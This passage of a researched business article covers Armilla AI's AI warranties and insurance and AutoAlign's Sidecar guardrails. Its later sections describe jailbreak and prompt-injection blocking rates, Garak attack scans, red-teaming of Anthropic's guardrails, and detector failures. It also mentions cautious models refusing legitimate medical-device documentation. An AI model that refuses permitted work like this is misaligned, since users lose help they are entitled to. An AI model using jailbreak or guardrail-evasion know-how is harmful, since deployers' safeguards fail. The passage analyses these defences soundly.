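The warranty also gave Armilla's tests more weight. A company that only certifies products risks its reputation when it approves a bad one. With the warranty, insurers would also lose money, so they had a reason to check Armilla's methods. Still, an assessment of a few hours can't cover every situation in which a product will be used. Armilla's announcements don't include the number of products that failed the assessment or the number of buyers who received a refund.

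Soon after Air Canada had to honour a refund that its chatbot had invented, Ramakrishnan said in BetaKit's *Y Combinator and Yoshua Bengio-backed Armilla AI secures $6 million CAD* that the warranty would have covered the error if the airline had used a model with Armilla's guarantee. This was a generous description of the warranty, which returned the licence fee, not the cost of a particular mistake. One invented refund also would not by itself show that a chatbot had missed its accuracy target.

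An invented example with a larger loss makes the difference clearer. A consultancy pays $100,000 a year for an AI tool that reads its clients' contracts. The seller promises the tool will find 95% of risky clauses, but it finds only 85%. A client signs a contract with a clause the tool missed, loses money and sues the consultancy.

| Cost to the consultancy | Amount | Warranty pays | Liability policy pays |
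|---|---|---|---|
| Licence fee for the tool | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Rechecking old contracts | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Defending the lawsuit | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 |
| Settling with the client | $600,000 | $0 | $575,000, after a $25,000 deductible |
| Total | $900,000 | $100,000 | $725,000 |

With only the warranty, the consultancy bears $800,000 of the cost. With only the liability policy, it bears $175,000, and with both, $75,000.

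The two products also cover different events. If the tool found 85% of risky clauses but no client sued, the warranty would refund the fee and the liability policy would pay nothing. If the tool found 96% and a client sued over one of the clauses it missed, the warranty would pay nothing, but the liability policy might cover the claim.

The consultancy may already have professional insurance that would cover the lawsuit. Ramakrishnan argued for a separate policy because most existing policies did not mention AI, so nobody could be sure they covered it. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and it can leave a customer arguing with its insurer after the loss.

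### The change of chief executive

Adamson was still chief executive when he spoke to Got in June 2023. By September the founders were using two company names. Armilla AI's *Armilla Assurance Launches Armilla Guaranteed™* (2023), the original announcement of the warranty, calls Ramakrishnan chief executive of "Armilla Assurance". Two days later Adamson appeared on a panel at the Toronto International Festival of Authors, and the festival's *Critical Conversations* (2023) lists him as chief executive of Armilla AI and a co-founder of Armilla Assurance. His undated note on the festival's website gives the same job title, so it probably dates from that autumn and doesn't show who runs Armilla now.

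The company's website also has a second version of the announcement, Armilla AI's *Armilla Launches Armilla Guaranteed™* (2023). It drops the word "Assurance" and so describes Ramakrishnan as chief executive of Armilla itself as early as September. The change looks like a later edit.

The RAI Institute (2023), a non-profit that certifies AI systems, made the earliest clear statement that Ramakrishnan ran Armilla AI when it announced a partnership with the company on 13 December. Ramakrishnan therefore probably became chief executive between 30 September and 13 December 2023. Armilla also closed a C$6 million funding round that December, six months after Adamson told Got that he was starting to raise money. Ramakrishnan announced the round as chief executive in February 2024.

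A later report, BetaKit's *AutoAlign spins off from Armilla AI, launches firewall solution for LLMs* (April 2024), seems to contradict these dates. BetaKit first reported that Adamson would stay on as chief executive, then that Ramakrishnan "will take over". By then Ramakrishnan had been using the title in public for four months. Either a formal step remained, or BetaKit treated an old change as new.

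### Armilla since the spin-off

Armilla has since become mainly an insurance business. In 2024 it became a coverholder, a firm that Lloyd's underwriters authorise to issue policies for them, and in April 2025 it launched its liability policy with Chaucer (2025). The policy covers legal costs and claims that arise when an AI system invents facts, gets worse over time or otherwise fails to work as intended. Ramakrishnan told Thaler (2025), in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*, that Armilla didn't need years of claims data to estimate how likely a model was to fail. This is plausible, but an insurer also needs to know how much a failure will cost in court, and testing a model reveals little about that. In January 2026 Armilla AI (2026) raised its maximum cover to US$25 million per organisation, and its website gives a limit of US$5 million per model. VCBacked's start-up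 database entry, *Armilla AI*, wrongly lists the US$25 million as money raised from investors. In October 2024 Ramakrishnan put the total raised at about US$5.5 million, in Hemmadi (2024), *Armilla AI hires TD executive as it chases insurance business*, although BetaKit had reported US$7 million that February.

Adamson no longer appears to have a working role at Armilla. When AutoAlign became a separate company in April 2024, with Adamson as interim chief executive, it announced that he would "stay involved with Armilla" but did not describe the role. Armilla AI's *About Armilla* now lists Ramakrishnan and four other people as its team, but not Adamson. *Armilla AI*, a third-party copy of an entry in the start-up accelerator Y Combinator's directory, describes him as chief executive of AutoAlign who "was" a co-founder of Armilla. This entry is weak evidence, because it also gives Ramakrishnan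 a title he held before becoming chief executive. Adamson may still own shares or give advice, but nothing on record since the spin-off shows him doing either. Newer accounts of the company tend to leave him out. Ivey Business School's *Virtually Guaranteed by Armilla AI* (2025), which introduces a teaching case about Armilla, names only Ramakrishnan as the company's founder.

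## AutoAlign and the separation of AI security from AI insurance

AutoAlign began as an Armilla product. Adamson told Got in June 2023 that it controlled the inputs to a generative AI model, fine-tuned the model (trained it further on chosen examples) and checked its outputs. On 23 April 2024 AutoAlign announced that it had become a separate company, with Adamson as interim chief executive and Hafiz as chief technology officer. According to Hemmadi, Hafiz had left Armilla at the start of that year, so the split was under way months before the announcement.

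### Protecting an AI system and insuring it

From September 2023 until the split, Armilla offered both AutoAlign and a warranty on AI products. Adamson told VentureBeat that there was "an inherent conflict" in making AI systems more robust and then insuring them.

For example, a company might sell guardrails for a bank's chatbot (software that checks what goes into and comes out of the model) and also insure the bank against the chatbot's mistakes. To set the premium, the company would have to judge how well its own guardrails work. If it found them weak, it would have to charge more for the insurance and admit that it sold the bank poor software. If the chatbot later misled a customer and the bank made a claim, the company would have to investigate a failure that might be its own fault.

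The conflict is worse when another company pays the claims. Swiss Re and other insurers backed Armilla's warranty, so Armilla could have earned money from guardrails while those insurers paid for the failures. The insurers would have had good reason to distrust Armilla's assessment of a system that Armilla had repaired. A company that paid claims from its own funds would have some reason to be honest, because it would lose money by selling weak guardrails. Adamson's argument therefore fits a business like Armilla better than it fits insurers in general.

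It also doesn't rule out assessing a system and then insuring it. Armilla still does both, and each of its liability policies includes a certification of the customer's AI system and a report on its risks (Armilla AI (2026)). Munich Re insures an AI tool for screening mortgages that it evaluated itself, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. An insurer that bears the loss wants an accurate assessment, because a generous one makes its premiums too low to cover the claims.

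Insurers have long worked this way. In 1896, fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association, which drafts safety codes. American car insurers funded an institute that became known for its crash tests. Insurers set standards and paid for tests, but other companies put up the buildings and made the cars. Adamson's argument applies only to insurers that also sell the repair.

Armilla still has a milder conflict of interest. It calls its certification independent, but it presumably earns more when it issues more policies, while its underwriters pay the claims. The underwriters can check its assessments against later claims, but this takes years. CSIS recommends that governments license separate organisations to verify AI systems, which would mean the seller no longer assesses them.

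Splitting a company also does little to remove a conflict of interest if the same people own both parts. The announcement did not disclose AutoAlign's owners, and VentureBeat reported that Armilla backed the company. If Armilla held shares in AutoAlign, it would still gain by judging AutoAlign's customers favorably. Adamson may also have had a commercial motive, since he said both businesses were "going gangbusters" and a separate company can seek its own investors.

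### How Sidecar worked

AutoAlign's first product as a separate company was Sidecar, which ran beside an LLM without changing the model. It checked the user's prompts going into the model and the replies coming out. If it rejected a reply, it sent the model instructions for correcting the reply.

This was a change from the 2023 product, which fine-tuned models. AutoAlign now argued that too much fine-tuning could make a model perform worse. A separate set of checks also stays in place when a company switches models. Customers could choose checks from a library or write their own, according to the notes to AIP Podcast's *Dan Adamson, Co-founder and CEO of AutoAlign*.

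Correcting a reply is most useful when a refusal would cause problems. Adamson gave VentureBeat the example of technical documentation for medical devices, which a cautious model may decline to discuss. He demonstrated Sidecar nudging a model to give a factual answer with references on a sensitive topic. But the model has to write its answer twice, which takes longer, and the second version can also be wrong.

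The most detailed public description of AutoAlign's checks is NVIDIA's *AutoAlign Integration*, a guide to using them with NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for controlling chatbots. The ten built-in checks include ones for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), toxic language, racial bias, confidential information and personal data. Developers set them separately for prompts and replies, so a bank could let customers type in their account numbers but stop the chatbot from repeating them.

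Most checks have a threshold between 0 and 1 that determines whether the software blocks the text. The default is 0.5, and a setting closer to 1 makes the check stricter, according to NVIDIA.

For personal data, the software masks the sensitive details and lets the rest of the text through. It recognises 22 types of personal data, from passport numbers to religion. These include names, dates and places, so masking every type everywhere would make many replies useless. Developers can write rules that turn on the masking only when certain types appear together. NVIDIA's sample has two such rules, one requiring a name, a card number and a bank account number, and the other a name, an email address and a date of birth.

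With these rules, a bank's chatbot would treat four replies as follows.

| The reply contains | Result |
|---|---|
| The name of a mortgage adviser | Unchanged |
| A customer's name and card number | Unchanged |
| A customer's name, card number and account number | Masked |
| A customer's name, email address and date of birth | Masked |

The bank wants the first result, because a customer needs to know whom to ask for. The second is usually a mistake, since a name together with a full card number is already sensitive. The bank could fix it by adding a rule for that pair. The software follows the rules it is given, so somebody at the bank has to think of each dangerous combination in advance.

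NVIDIA's sample does not include the correction step that AutoAlign advertised. If any check except the one for personal data fails, the chatbot displays an apology and stops. Developers could add a correction step by writing their own sequence, but only AutoAlign's publicity describes Sidecar making corrections.

### The 2024 test results

In June 2024 AutoAlign published a white paper on Sidecar's performance with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The company used Garak, a program that tests a model against known kinds of attack. The tests covered jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text a model is processing.

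| Attacks blocked | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, GPT-4 | 88.8% | 100% |
| Jailbreaks, Claude 3 Haiku | 98.3% | 100% |
| Prompt injection, GPT-4 | 14.3% | 100% |
| Prompt injection, Claude 3 Haiku | 38.4% | 100% |

The large improvement on prompt injection shows that both models needed help with that kind of attack in 2024. The perfect scores are less informative because the company's announcement did not give the number of attempts. As a rule of thumb, if a system blocks all *n* attempts in a random sample, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 attempts, that limit is 1%, or about ten successes for an attacker who tries a thousand times.

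That calculation also depends on future attacks resembling those in the test. They may not, because real attackers change their approach when it fails. Garak's attacks were known in advance, and AutoAlign used what it called "highly focused" controls. The company may have tuned those controls to the kinds of attack in the test.

A guardrail that blocked every message would also score 100%. To judge Sidecar, a customer would also need to know how often it blocked harmless requests. If a bank's chatbot receives 100,000 harmless questions a day, blocking 1% of them would leave 1,000 unanswered. The announcement did not include this rate, although Hafiz said that Sidecar did not degrade the models' performance.

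*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of technical papers, describes a guardrail system from Anthropic that refused 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for an earlier version. Testers spent 1,700 hours attacking the system and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on many forbidden questions. This is much stronger evidence than a perfect score from a scanner, because the testers were looking for new ways in.

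The same digest covers Google DeepMind's finding that detectors trained on short texts failed badly on long ones. A company that tests its guardrails on brief customer questions can't assume they will work when someone pastes in a long contract.

### Adamson on model providers and prototypes

Adamson drew the broad conclusion from the white paper that "AI hazard mitigation should not be left to model providers". He was selling the alternative, but he had a point. OpenAI can't know which details a particular bank considers confidential, and the bank may use models from several providers and want the same rules for all of them.

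Providers have an advantage that he left out. Anthropic's newer system includes a probe, a small detector that reads signals inside the model while it works. An outside company usually can't do this with a commercial model like GPT-4, because it sees only the text going in and out. Anthropic found that the probe worked better alongside a separate model that checked the text, since the two tended to make different mistakes. *Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what AI models can do, similarly recommends combining several layers of control because each has its own characteristic ways of failing. This supports having outside checks as well as the provider's safeguards, a more modest claim than Adamson's.

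He also thought that worries about safety were holding back the whole market. In April 2024 he told VentureBeat that companies were building many prototypes but putting few into production, and that more than three-quarters of chief information and technology officers gave risk as the main reason. VentureBeat cited no survey for that figure. His general observation is plausible for banks and hospitals at the time, but a prototype can also fail because it costs too much or isn't useful, which guardrails don't fix.

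AutoAlign's agreement with the Canadian arm of the accounting firm KPMG, announced with the spin-off, was meant to help such companies. KPMG had a set of principles for trustworthy AI, and AutoAlign would match each principle to checks in Sidecar. A principle on privacy, for instance, might become a set of masking rules. Adamson said clients could set up the checks once and keep them when they changed models.

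This works well for principles about what a chatbot may write, but less well for fairness, because a check for biased language can't detect a lending model that offers women worse terms in neutral language. Finding that requires the kind of testing that Armilla did on insurance prices. KPMG agreed only to include AutoAlign as an option for its clients, and neither company named a client that had used it.

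### From chatbots to smart glasses

In March 2025 AutoAlign, which then had ten employees, released a free browser extension for the public under the name Sidecar. It checked facts in chatbot replies, news articles and other online text, marked possible errors and linked to sources (AutoAlign, 2025). The links matter, as they do in DDIQ's reports, because the checker can also make mistakes, and AutoAlign published no error rate with the launch.

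Three weeks later, on 31 March 2025, AutoAlign moved into a different market when it launched Visor, an assistant for factory workers and repair technicians, at the Hannover Messe industrial fair in Germany. Field Technologies Online's *AutoAlign Unveils 'Visor', The AI Assistant Revolutionizing Industrial Operations* (2025) describes the launch. The customer supplies manuals, videos, sensor data and maintenance notes. Technicians wearing smart glasses or carrying a phone receive spoken or visual instructions for each step of a job, and a warning if they miss one.

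Adamson's profile in b2match's *Global Innovation Summit 2025* (2025), written for an event at the fair, no longer calls him interim chief executive. It describes AutoAlign as an industrial AI company whose "AI Supervisor" technology monitors AI processes and corrects errors as they happen. This is close to the original idea of Sidecar, so some of the security work probably continued in the new product.

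AutoAlign kept to its new direction. Its exhibitor entry for the ALL IN conference later in 2025, Swapcard's *AutoAlign AI*, mentions only Visor. On 21 April 2026 Adamson was due to speak at MRO Americas, an aircraft maintenance conference, on how wearable tools could help airlines and repair shops as experienced technicians retire. Aviation Week's *TechHub 2026 Presentations* (2026) lists him as chief executive and co-founder.

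The slides for that talk, AutoAlign's *The Cost of Retirements in MRO*, include two figures under the heading "Proven Results": automatic record-keeping saved each technician 200 to 300 hours a year, which would be 10% to 15% of a 2,000-hour working year, and rework, scrap and audit effort fell by 20% to 40%. The slides don't identify the customers or explain how the savings were measured. Source from Ontario's *AutoAlign AI*, a trade directory entry, lists BASF, Honda and the car parts maker Toyotetsu as clients, but doesn't connect them with these results.

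According to the slides, Visor also learns from use and from experts' work. This could preserve a retiring mechanic's knowledge, along with any bad habits. Adamson had seen the same danger in 2016 in self-driving cars that copied other drivers. An aircraft repair shop would need someone to approve each procedure Visor learned before another technician followed it, a step the slides do not mention.

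It is unclear whether AutoAlign still sells Sidecar. An undated directory entry from MaRS, a Toronto innovation centre, describes the company as a provider of AI security, but descriptions from late 2025 onwards concern industrial work. *AutoAlign*, an entry from the business incubator Venturelab, lists military vehicle repair as another possible use of its technology. Source from Ontario names Henry Long as Adamson's co-founder and does not mention Hafiz. In July 2026 the company still had fewer than 20 staff and was hiring an engineer to work on computer vision, robotics and smart devices (AutoAlign's *Senior AI Engineer* (2026)).
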